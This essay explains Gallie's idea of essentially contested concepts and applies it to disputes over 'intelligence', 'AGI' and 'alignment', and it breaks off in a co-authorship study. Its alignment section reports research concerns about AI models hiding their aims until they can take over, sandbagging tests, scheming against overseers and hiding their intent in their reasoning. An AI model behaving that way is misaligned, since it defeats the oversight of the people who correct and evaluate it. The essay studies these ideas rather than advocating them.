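# Essentially contested concepts and the disputes over "intelligence", "AGI" and "alignment"

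## What is an essentially contested concept?

An essentially contested concept is one whose proper use involves endless disputes about what that use is. The disputes are genuine, and the people in them can be perfectly reasonable. Standard examples are art, democracy and social justice. The term comes from *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a paper the British philosopher W. B. Gallie read to the Aristotelian Society in 1956. It has since spread through political theory, law and the social sciences, where it is often used loosely. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron complained that its use in law reviews had "run wild", and that writers now apply it to almost any heated dispute with no end in sight.

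Gallie meant something narrower. People who disagree over whether a painter worked in oils or tempera ordinarily agree on what the words mean and need only look harder at the picture. People who disagree over whether the picture is a work of art may well disagree about how anyone ought to use the term "work of art". When disputes of this second sort persist, onlookers tend to attribute them to a clash of interests or tastes that the arguments merely rationalise, or (among philosophers) to some metaphysical affliction of the disputants. Gallie accepted that both things happen, but he thought that respectable arguments and evidence also sustained some disputes that no argument could resolve, and he wanted to explain how.

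### The championship and the seven conditions

Gallie explains the idea with an invented sport, something like skittles, in which players only bowl at objects. Each team has its own style, relying on speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. There are no points, no official judges and no date on which the season ends, and being "the champions" simply means playing the game best. Every team has a core of loyal supporters, and a fine performance or loud applause can win over floating supporters. At any given moment one team has the biggest and noisiest following, and everybody may concede that it is the effective champion. But the other teams' followers still call their own side "the true champions" or "morally the champions", because they believe their team bowls best. The teams are therefore also competing over how the game should be judged.

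The championship meets all seven of Gallie's conditions. "The champions" is *appraisive* because the word credits a team with a valued achievement. People value that achievement as a whole, but it is *internally complex*, since every throw combines speed with some direction and height. It is therefore *variously describable*. One supporter may rank speed above direction and another direction above speed, and neither ranking is absurd before anyone has tried the styles out. The achievement is also *open*, which means that changing circumstances can modify it considerably, in ways nobody can predict or prescribe. If an alley suits fast bowling, the speed team's admirers say the team has shown what speed bowling really is, and if it does not, they say the team has shown what speed can do when everything is against it.

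Gallie sketched in a footnote why he needed all four of these conditions. If something is complex and can be described along several dimensions, but calling it by its name implies no praise, insisting on one description over another is pointless unless there is some special reason of evidence or method. If the name does imply praise but the concept isn't open, experience might eventually show that one ranking persuades everybody. Openness prevents that because future conditions may reveal unsuspected virtues in any of the teams.

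Gallie's fifth condition is that each party knows that others contest its use of the concept and has at least some appreciation of the criteria those others rely on. People use such a concept, as he put it, "both aggressively and defensively".

These five conditions define an essentially contested concept, but Gallie saw that they fit a *radically confused* term equally well. Such a term covers two or more concepts, and the quarrel over it stops once people tell them apart. The teams, for example, may be playing different games, with one trying to bowl fast and the other to bowl straight. Both aims are sensible, and the teams quarrel only because they use one word for both.

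He therefore added two conditions to justify continuing the contest. The first is that the teams share an *exemplar*. Each must have derived its style, by imitation and adaptation, from an original team or tradition of teams whose way of playing they all accept as the way to play. The speed team and the direction team then disagree about what was most important in the same admired performance, so it makes sense to say that they want the same title. The second is that the *competition plausibly improves* what they admire. The speed team might never have become so fast had it not been trying to win supporters from the direction team, and vice versa.

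Gallie hedged this defence heavily. He allowed that rivalry might wreck the activity that the concept exists to praise, and that even where it does some good it may do more harm, for instance if the players and their supporters ruin themselves by neglecting their proper business. He also did not claim that his real examples fitted exactly. The phrase "a Christian life" came closest. Democracy fitted reasonably well: it can mean primarily the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, the equal right of all citizens to reach political office, or continuous participation in political life, and its exemplar is a long and vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. But he asked whether fighting over the word might be more likely to inflame conflict than to improve democracy, and he declined to answer. He admitted that he could not apply the exemplar condition directly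 to art, since there have been many independent artistic traditions. He required only that a concept conform "sufficiently closely" for its contestedness to explain how people argue with it, and much of the later trouble with the idea comes from the looseness of this standard.

### Argument without a knock-out

Gallie noted that the idea that competition brings improvement resembles a familiar account of science, in which knowledge advances as rival hypotheses compete, but he also pointed out a difference. Scientists acknowledge general methods for deciding between hypotheses, even if nobody has fully formalised them, and most theories sooner or later suffer a "definite or judicial knock-out". An essentially contested concept never does, because there is no such method for deciding which team has best carried on the exemplar's play.

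A reader may fairly ask in what sense the parties are then arguing at all. Gallie replied with the case of a wavering supporter who follows a team whose style lies midway between two others. A rival team bowls so well that the supporter sees more fully what they had always admired in the exemplar, and changes sides. Firmer supporters of the old team stay but are a little shaken, and even supporters of the most distant team take notice. The same evidence has some force for everybody and is decisive for the waverer. The conversion is justified given what the waverer already believed, and a psychologist's account of its causes would leave that justification out. Gallie granted that no logic explains why speed first appealed to some people and direction to others. He also conceded that the conversion is justified only if the waverer cannot stay uncommitted indefinitely. He thought people usually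 have to choose in religion and politics. This part of his defence does not apply where people can comfortably decline to choose between two uses of a word.

Gallie also considered what would happen if the parties recognised that their concept was essentially contested, meaning that they saw having opponents as part of the activity itself. He hoped that each side would come to value rival uses as a permanent source of useful criticism, and that the quality of argument would rise markedly. But he also saw that people who had been counting on converting everyone by logic might lose that hope and decide "to damn the heretics and to exterminate the unwanted". He gave this possibility less weight because he thought such people want quick victories anyway and were never relying on reason. He offered no evidence for either outcome, and the hopeful one describes how a reasonable person would respond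 rather than predicting how real disputants will.

### What the critics said

Much of the criticism concerns the word "essentially". In the 1970s the political theorist Steven Lukes called power an essentially contested concept, and K. I. Macdonald objected that the dispute was between people's differing values, not within the concept. Clarke (1979) took up that exchange in *Eccentrically Contested Concepts*. He argued that calling a concept contested describes a contest, whereas calling it *contestable* attributes part of the contest to some feature of the concept. He thought that only the second claim made sense, but that its implications were ruinous, because if the concept itself licenses the conflict, one person's eccentric use is as valid as anyone else's.

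On Waldron's more modest reading, "essentially" means that the disagreement is about the core of the concept and not just its edges. People who argue about borderline cases of "tall" still agree on the clear ones, whereas people who argue about democracy disagree about what makes the clear cases clear. A reply to relativism can begin with the wavering supporter, who can have better and worse reasons for her choice. The philosopher Christine Swanton went further and maintained that some uses of a contested concept can be better than others. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the disputes are endless. If one use is better and people can find this out, it is no longer obvious why the dispute should go on forever.

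Another approach, taken by John Rawls, Ronald Dworkin and Lukes, explains what the parties have in common by distinguishing a shared *concept* from the several *conceptions* people form of it. In Dworkin's 1972 example, a father tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to cases he never thought of, and he is ready to learn from them that one of his examples was mistaken. He is telling them to be fair, and his own conception is only his best attempt to say what fairness is. The distinction explains, without appealing to an ancestral exemplar, how people can disagree about the same thing. The difficulty is deciding how much the shared concept contains. If it contains very little, two parties might both accept it and still be talking about different things, but if it contains a lot, they already agree about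 the core and disagree only about peripheral matters.

Gallie allowed the exemplar of democracy to be several historically independent traditions, provided that they were similar enough. An exemplar this loose can hardly separate contested concepts from confused ones, because two senses of a confused word may also have similar histories. David-Hillel Ruben and Simon Evnine nonetheless build on the idea. They take the disputes to be about who is the true successor to the exemplar, or who belongs to the tradition that descends from it. This makes the disputes easy to understand, since churches and political parties often have them, but it traces them to the tradition rather than the concept.

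The most thorough examination is Pennanen's (2021) dissertation, *Essentially Contested Concepts*, which shares Gallie's title and runs to more than 500 pages. He concluded that attempts to make a firm enough case for the existence of such concepts "have arguably failed". He looked for a special structure that would guarantee that a concept provokes endless dispute, and found none. He also argued that Gallie's list mixes semantic conditions, which concern what words mean, with pragmatic ones, which concern what people do with words in a setting. The first four conditions are semantic, while recognition of rivals, the exemplar and the improving competition are pragmatic.

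Pennanen kept the idea. On his account, contestedness arises when people use a word to put forward their solution to an important shared problem and try to persuade others that it is the best one. A word can be essentially contested in one setting and ordinary in another, and the disputants need not have exactly the same concept in mind. This seems the most defensible version of Gallie's thesis. The drawback is that one can no longer tell whether a word is essentially contested just by checking it against a list. One has to look at who is using it, against whom and for what purpose.

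### Two ways to examine a dispute

The philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* offers a method for doing part of this. It begins with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it. Once everyone sees this, there is nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. The same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between two people and a substantive one between two others.

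Chalmers's test is to bar the disputed word and see whether the parties still disagree about something that was part of the original dispute. People who disagree over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can drop "murderer" and still disagree over whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck. People who disagree over whether Pluto is a planet will probably have nothing left to disagree about once they drop "planet". For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers has a variant he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The gambit is to call these freedom-1 and freedom-2 and ask whether the two philosophers disagree about either of them, for instance about which one moral responsibility requires. If they do, they now have a clearer question to work on; otherwise,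 their dispute was only about the word.

The test has an exception, because some words may express ideas so basic that without them the parties cannot state a real disagreement. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, thinks it rare, and gives the example of a language whose only moral term is "good". The exception matters for Gallie. If the rival supporters can't use the term "the champions", they can still ask which team plays best. If they can't use "best" or its synonyms either, they may agree on every fact about speed and direction and be unable to say what divides them. The test alone doesn't show whether they merely like different things or disagree about value and no longer have the words to say so.

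Chalmers himself gives a further reason for caution in calling a dispute merely verbal, which is that some words carry consequences. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, analyse disputes in which people argue over a word because of these consequences. Suppose two cooks taste the same chilli, and one calls it spicy while the other says it isn't. They agree on how it tastes, but nobody in that kitchen adds more spice to a dish that counts as spicy, so what they call it affects whether they add more. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which each speaker tacitly recommends a way of using a word by using it that way.

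Their more serious example is whether waterboarding is torture. Suppose one speaker follows the United Nations definition, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to extract information or to punish. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which reserved the word for pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or lasting serious impairment. Both may be right in their own sense of the word, but they still have a disagreement worth arguing about, over which sense should govern law and moral judgement.

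In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Teresa Marques objects that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values, and that a full account needs stronger commitments about what norms and values are. It is easy to accept that such negotiation is not sufficient, since two people might negotiate over a word merely for convenience, without differing in their values. But her objection does not undermine Plunkett and Sundell's more limited point that a genuine disagreement does not show that the parties mean the same thing by their words.

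Gallie contrasted contested concepts with confused ones, which have no common exemplar. He supposed that a dispute over a confused concept would lose its point once people told the different senses apart. In the torture case, everyone can tell the two definitions apart, but the dispute continues because each side wants the word and the consequences that come with it.

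## Do "intelligence" and "AGI" meet Gallie's conditions?

"Intelligence" fits Gallie's account fairly well. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI with broad, roughly human-level ability) fits it less well. Aguilera Briones (2026), one of the few writers to apply Gallie to AI by name, argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that intelligence, and with it general intelligence, is appraisive, internally complex, open to revision and contested by parties who know that others contest it. He doesn't decide whether those parties share an exemplar. The partial fit is enough for his prediction that more evidence about what AI systems can do will not end the dispute by itself. Where the judgments below go beyond his, they are this report's own applications of Gallie's conditions.

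### Praise, complexity and openness

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, make the fullest case that both words are appraisive. They argue that intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, so calling behaviour intelligent also means judging it desirable. Health and well-being are thick concepts too, and anyone who sets out to measure them has to decide what is worth having. They say the same of AGI, because defining it requires deciding which tasks count and what counts as good machine behaviour.

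Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find choices about what to value throughout the literature on AGI. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most work of economic value, which assumes that other work matters less. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) rejects purely economic definitions but leaves out physical tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" includes a physical task, since it requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee. The three researchers conclude that there is no agreed definition of AGI because people's values conflict.

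That conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. A concept can be thick without provoking endless dispute, since people may share the values it carries. Some definitions are also chosen for practical reasons. *Levels of AGI* defines AGI by what a system can do, and ignores whether it thinks as humans do, partly because capabilities are easier for researchers to test. People with the same values could still disagree about that choice.

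Still, "intelligence" seems to meet the appraisive condition. "AGI" seems to meet it too, though it is a slightly odd case because some people who use the word dread AGI itself. Someone who thinks AGI would be a catastrophe still credits it with a formidable achievement, just as a sports fan can call a hated rival "the champions".

Whether intelligence meets the complexity condition depends partly on how one interprets *g*, a hidden factor meant to explain why people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have long debated it. If intelligence were simply *g*, and *g* were a single cause, intelligence would have no parts to rank. Critics reply that the statistics are consistent with a common cause but also with other causal structures. One can also treat *g* as shorthand for the correlation between test scores, which would not make intelligence any less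 complex.

The competing definitions of AGI clearly show the different rankings. Aguilera Briones sorts them into five families by what each counts as the achievement, and adds a sixth position, that no threshold should be set. He then applies them to a claim he constructed from the public debate of 2023–2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

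| Family | What it counts | Main example | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Output on a set of tasks | Popular claims that AI beats people at most tasks | Can pass, if one accepts the chosen tasks |
| Economic | Replacing human workers | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Capability levels | Place on scales of skill and breadth | Google DeepMind's levels | Falls short, at "Emerging AGI" |
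| Psychometric | The whole ability profile of a well-educated adult | A 2025 proposal by 33 authors | Fails, with poor long-term memory storage |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency in learning unfamiliar tasks | François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles | Fails, with a best 2025 contest score of 24% |
| No threshold | Nothing | The view that intelligence is too value-laden for one definition | Refuses to answer |

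The claim is persuasive partly because it uses the phrase "a well-educated adult". In the psychometric family, the phrase sets a demanding standard because a system must match such a person in every area. Under this claim, a system only has to produce better output than that person on tasks the claimant picks.

Aguilera Briones acknowledges that this establishes little. He chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring himself, and no second rater has tried to reproduce his results. To test whether his grouping of the definitions produced the result, he grouped them a second way, but he kept the distinction between output and underlying capacity on which the result depends. The evidence is also old. A contest score of 24% doesn't show what the systems of late 2026 can do, so the table is better evidence that the definitions can lead to different verdicts than of whether today's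 systems meet any of them.

It also raises a worry for Gallie's account. Aguilera Briones calls three prominent definitions "three quantities", not three estimates of one. If that is right, the parties may be like the teams of which one bowls for speed and the other for straightness, and their dispute may be a confusion over a word rather than an essential contest. Only an exemplar that they all share could show that they are contesting the same concept.

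Openness is the easiest condition to meet. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that people could once expect AI to meet the various definitions of AGI at about the same time, as it progressed smoothly from the level of a chimp to that of a human. Progress turned out to be jagged, with systems excelling at some things and failing at others, so AI could meet some definitions well before others. This is the sort of unforeseen circumstance Gallie had in mind. An author can close an individual definition by fixing the test in advance, but cannot stop others from changing what they mean by the word.

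### Do the parties know they are in a contest?

Gallie's fifth condition requires each party to recognise that others contest its use of the concept. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, give a reason to doubt that "AGI" meets this condition. They describe a trap they call the Illusion of Consensus, in which a familiar term makes people think they agree about goals when they don't. They say the vast majority of references to AGI in journalism, marketing and research fall into this trap by repeating claims about AGI uncritically. They exempt *Levels of AGI*, which explicitly calls for investigating the disagreements.

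The same paper cites Mulligan and others, who argue that privacy is an essentially contested concept and that disagreement about it is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues want readers to treat disagreement over AGI as a signal of conflicting values, which is close to Gallie's hope for contests that their participants recognise. But if they are right about the illusion, most people who use the word aren't yet in such a contest. The condition holds among specialists but not in much of the wider discussion. "Intelligence" meets it more fully, since people have argued publicly for a century about what intelligence tests measure.

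### Is the human mind the exemplar?

The human mind is the obvious candidate for Gallie's original exemplar. *Levels of AGI* traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly any operational job that would otherwise need a human. Every definition that Aguilera Briones scored also uses a human standard of some kind.

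A dispute in philosophy shows how an exemplar might work here. In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their premise that humans are paradigm examples of general intelligence and a pocket calculator lacks it. They say that we judge other people by their behaviour without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines the same way.

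The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments there that a large enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers, yet nobody would think it intelligent. When we credit other people with intelligence, he argued, we rely on the belief that they do something similar to what we do. A glance is good evidence that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but not once a shopper learns that many people have been manufacturing imitations. Another commenter, Will Conner, thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. The *Nature* article had said that it doesn't, just as the Oracle of Delphi didn't need to speak unprompted to count as intelligent.

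These people all take human beings as their example of intelligence but disagree about which human qualities matter most. This looks much like Gallie's speed team and direction team admiring the same performance, and it is the best evidence that "intelligence" is essentially contested.

One difficulty is that agreeing to compare machines with humans commits people to less than accepting an exemplar does. The comparison leaves open whether the human is an average adult, an educated one, an expert or everybody together, and these give very different thresholds. Another is that Gallie's teams got their styles by imitating the original team, whereas language models learned, according to one of the *Nature* authors, through processes unlike human learning.

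The second is that some parties reject the human exemplar. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal "universal intelligence" in 2007, meant to apply to any agent. Others deny that humans have *general* intelligence, a view that Chen and his co-authors call coherent but set aside. So "intelligence" meets the condition among those who take human thought as their model. "AGI" fits less well, because there is no AGI that everyone accepts as the original, and the parties have to borrow their exemplar from a different kind of thing.

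### Has the rivalry improved anything?

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the most promising case. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than as high performance, and built puzzles that humans find easy and that memorisation doesn't solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the year's contest drew 1,455 teams and that paper submissions nearly doubled to 90. The top score on the second version of the test was 24%. A year later the winner reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and all the winning solutions are open source.

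Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues suspect that ARC ends up as one more benchmark on which people chase top scores, encouraged by the media. Another problem is that competition between teams on one test is different from competition between rival definitions.

Better evidence comes from the third version, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into small game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. Because Chollet's definition concerns efficiency, the test counts the actions a player needs. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it had expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI even after AI could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra then used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. A score for finishing the games alone would not have revealed this. A minority definition therefore led people to measure something others had neglected,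 and the result showed its own supporters that their expectation was wrong.

Gallie asked only that a dispute plausibly lead to improvement, and "AGI" meets that standard, though nobody knows whether researchers would have built equally good tests without the dispute. In the broader debate over "intelligence", critics of human testing have pointed out that teachers' expectations and the fear of confirming a stereotype affect groups of test-takers differently. This is at least the kind of correction Gallie hoped opponents would supply.

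### Confusion, vagueness or a bad concept

Chen, Belkin and colleagues think most of the trouble is confusion that can be cleared up. In their view, people demand perfection or mastery of everything, which no individual human has, and confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. Erika Johnson, reporting on the commentary for the University of California, describes their alternative as three levels of evidence: conversation and basic literacy, then expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, then revolutionary discoveries. They held that the best models had already reached the second level, and that few humans reach the third.

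Some disputants surely have confused general intelligence with superintelligence, but the commentary may be confused too. *Turing cycles* (2026) faults it for slipping from general intelligence to the term AGI. The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that it dismisses demands for a body as bias in favour of humans, although its own opening definition is about humans, describing a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. More importantly, Maudlin isn't asking for perfection or superintelligence, so his objection remains even if one accepts every distinction the commentary draws.

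Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, it didn't matter which one a speaker meant, because people used the word to contrast ambitious systems with ones that could only filter spam or read zip codes. Now the best systems satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others, so three people can use the word and wrongly think they are discussing the same thing. She would prefer that people name the milestone they care about, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

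This explains the timing of the dispute better than Gallie does. Strictly, though, her cloud contains ambiguity as well as vagueness. People who argue about whether someone is "tall" share a scale, but those who define AGI by jobs don't share one with those who define it by learning efficiency. Her remedy amounts to Chalmers's test of barring the disputed word, and it should work well for forecasters who want to know what will happen. It will help less with Maudlin and the *Nature* authors, because they would still disagree about what makes a performance intelligent.

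The philosopher Shannon Vallor would drop the concept of general intelligence. In a post that *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) reproduces, she compares it to phlogiston and the aether, substances scientists once believed in, and says it "does not refer to anything real". In her abstract for a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, she urges scientists to help delegitimise the concept in research and policy, and to ask instead which intelligent capabilities people and the planet need but don't yet have.

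If Vallor is right, the concept of AGI is on course to be decisively discredited, which Gallie thought never happens to contested concepts. But her argument targets *general* intelligence, and she still speaks of intelligent capabilities, so it doesn't discredit "intelligence" itself. It also has less force against the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because a system could outperform people at most paid work even if no single general ability explained its success.

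### The claims of September 2026

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created, and "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published within days, noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman himself agreed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that what AGI is remains unsettled.

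The society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and found that none was generally accepted. It had to use evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. It also included a list of ten varied tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had said that completing eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software through which a model plays the games. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9% figure. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the test on the standard harness, and it declined to call Astra AGI. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that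 an assembled system had earned the higher score, while the product on sale was a model. In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, again with an adapter. It scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

All sides can accept these numbers and still disagree about how much they matter, as Gallie would predict. But part of this disagreement goes away once people say whether they are assessing the model alone or the model with its memory software.

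ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so a moved threshold doesn't explain its refusal. If anyone's standard shifted, it may have been Huang's. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had already declared AGI once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents. As the headline implies, he also had a commercial interest in the claim.

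The sceptics also had different complaints. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, a claim that evidence could settle. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that no definition was stable enough to support a verdict, an objection that a higher score would not resolve. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

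The continued disagreement after a score of 99.9% therefore does little to support Gallie. Vagueness, ambiguity and commercial interest would all have produced the same result, and a few months is a short time in which to judge whether a dispute is endless. Better evidence would be two people who agreed about everything Astra can and can't do, were clear about what each meant, and still had reasons to offer each other about which abilities matter. Maudlin and the *Nature* authors come fairly close to this over "intelligence", but Brockman and Walsh do not over "AGI", because Walsh takes it to mean matching all human cognitive abilities and Brockman never said what he meant by it.

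## Is "alignment" one contested concept or several, and does it matter for safety research?

"Alignment" seems to name several concepts, though people who mean the same one may still disagree about values in the way Gallie described. To align two things is to bring them into agreement, so calling an AI aligned leaves open what has to agree with what. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, sorts the main answers into three ideals.

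They call the first *Task Reliability*. An AI is aligned in this sense if it does what people want it to do. Its measurable behaviour has to match what its developers intend, so a model that describes a picture wrongly is to that extent misaligned.

The second ideal, *Social Judiciousness*, concerns deployed AI and the institutions around it. A system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wanted, fails this standard if it also makes users addicted or polarised.

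The third is *Takeover Avoidance*, where the worry is about the aims of a future, very capable system. If those aims conflicted with human interests, the system would have reason to hide them until nobody could interfere, so good behaviour before then would be weak evidence of alignment.

### When the ideals conflict

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński claim that these ideals compete, and their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods. Someone concerned with social harm has reason to reduce hallucination, because a model that repeats misinformation from its training data spreads it further. This harm comes from incompetence, so a more competent model would cause less of it.

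Someone concerned with takeover fears a competent model with the wrong aim. A model with a more accurate picture of the world may also be better at recognizing its own situation, including when people are testing it. It could use that knowledge to scheme against its overseers or to *sandbag* (deliberately do badly on a test). On this view, reducing a model's false statements may be a step backwards unless it is accompanied by specific countermeasures.

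The argument is plausible, but Jha and colleagues don't measure the effect. They leave for future research the question of how much methods that reduce hallucination also increase the abilities a model would need for scheming. The answer may depend on the method. Teaching a model to admit that it doesn't know something might add less to those abilities than giving it better access to facts.

Some of their other examples are better supported. OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5, which illustrates how a developer can improve a model's mathematics while making it less truthful elsewhere. They also cite OpenAI research from the same year on models that write out their reasoning before answering. Training such a model to keep its reasoning inoffensive may leave the bad behaviour in place and teach it to hide its intent.

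Such conflicts are compatible with one complex ideal as well as with three separate ones, so Jha and colleagues' conclusion that no single ideal could unify the three doesn't follow from them. In Gallie's championship, a bowler who throws harder may lose accuracy, yet speed and accuracy both belong to playing well. The two questions need separate treatment, and applying Gallie's conditions to them goes beyond *Position*.

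### The standard: a contest of values

Disagreement about the standard looks like a real contest. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considered six things with which an AI might align:

- **Instructions.** An AI that takes these literally may repeat the mistake of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.
- **Intentions.** People sometimes intend harm, or form intentions on bad information.
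- **Revealed preferences,** meaning those that a person's behaviour shows. They include addictions, and people who have known only deprivation may have learned to want very little.
- **Informed preferences,** meaning those a person would have if rational and well informed. A rational and well-informed person can still be malicious.
- **Interests.** Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal.
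- **Values.** An AI would do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this.

Gabriel preferred the last option, in the form of principles that can also leave room for people's instructions and interests. The next question is whose values to use. Because people hold "reasonable and contrasting beliefs about value", he thought the task was to find fair principles they can endorse despite those differences. He thought it a mistake to look for the true moral theory and build it into machines.

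He also doubted that engineers could solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they liked afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, which resembles moral theories on which people should maximise good outcomes. It is less obvious how to use reinforcement learning to build a system that respects rights. An engineer's choice of method may therefore favour one side of a moral dispute before anyone has debated it.

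This dispute is close to those Gallie described, which are sustained by respectable arguments. It also passes Chalmers's test, which is to bar the disputed word and see whether the disagreement remains. People who stop saying "alignment" can still disagree about whether a chatbot should help a user do something legal but self-destructive. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. That makes the question clearer but doesn't settle it, because the people who bear the costs may not be the ones who benefit.

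Specialists also know that others use "alignment" differently, as Gallie's fifth condition requires. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) acknowledged that people often mean subtly different things by the word. The paper adopted "helpful, honest, and harmless" as a working definition and left open whose interests count and how to combine them. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguished direct alignment from social alignment, which considers the welfare of everyone a system affects.

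"Alignment" fits less well the requirement that an essentially contested concept be a term of praise. Calling an AI aligned is a compliment only if the standard is a good one, and an AI that faithfully carries out a fraudster's intentions meets a standard that few people admire. People's values also conflict little over AI takeover, since almost nobody wants it. Jha and colleagues infer that researchers who prefer another ideal must find takeover implausible. That inference is too strong, because someone might think takeover possible and still give priority to people whom AI is harming now. But much of the disagreement is about what will happen, and evidence could in principle settle that part.

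### The object: a borrowed word

Disagreement about what has to be aligned looks more like ambiguity. An engineer who improves image captions and a researcher who worries about superintelligence aren't offering rival accounts of the same achievement, unless their uses of the word derive from an exemplar they both accept.

Jha and colleagues trace the earliest uses of "alignment" to work on highly advanced AI, including a 2014 research agenda called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They date the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others used it in research on what became the takeover ideal. Academics and companies then adopted the phrase, and it gained more meanings.

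But adopting a word doesn't mean accepting an exemplar. Gallie's exemplar is an admired achievement, whereas the early work on alignment described a problem that nobody had solved. Many people who work on the other ideals also deny that this early work has any special authority. Some researchers on social harm say that speculation about takeover distracts from concrete harms, and one prominent critic calls it "nonsense". Others don't describe their own work as alignment research, though Jha and colleagues grouped their concerns under that heading.

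The best evidence for a shared exemplar is the phrase "thick alignment", which some researchers on social harm adopted in 2023. The contrast with "thin" suggests that they think others have too narrow a view of something both groups want, which is how rival supporters talk in Gallie's account. An older possible exemplar is a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that if people can't effectively interfere with a machine, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire". Supporters of all three ideals could accept this, but only because it is so general that it leaves open whether the danger lies in a faulty product, an unjust institution or a hostile superintelligence.

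On balance, most later users seem to have borrowed only the word. If so, "alignment" is closer to what Gallie called a radically confused concept, although each of its senses is coherent and the social sense is itself genuinely contested.

### Has the ambiguity divided researchers?

If the ambiguity matters for research, its effects might show in who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics, which correspond roughly to the takeover and social ideals. Jha and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a study of citations.

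Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected 6,442 papers using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and then a language model. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list; 9.5% of the papers had keywords from both. They classified authors in the same way and linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

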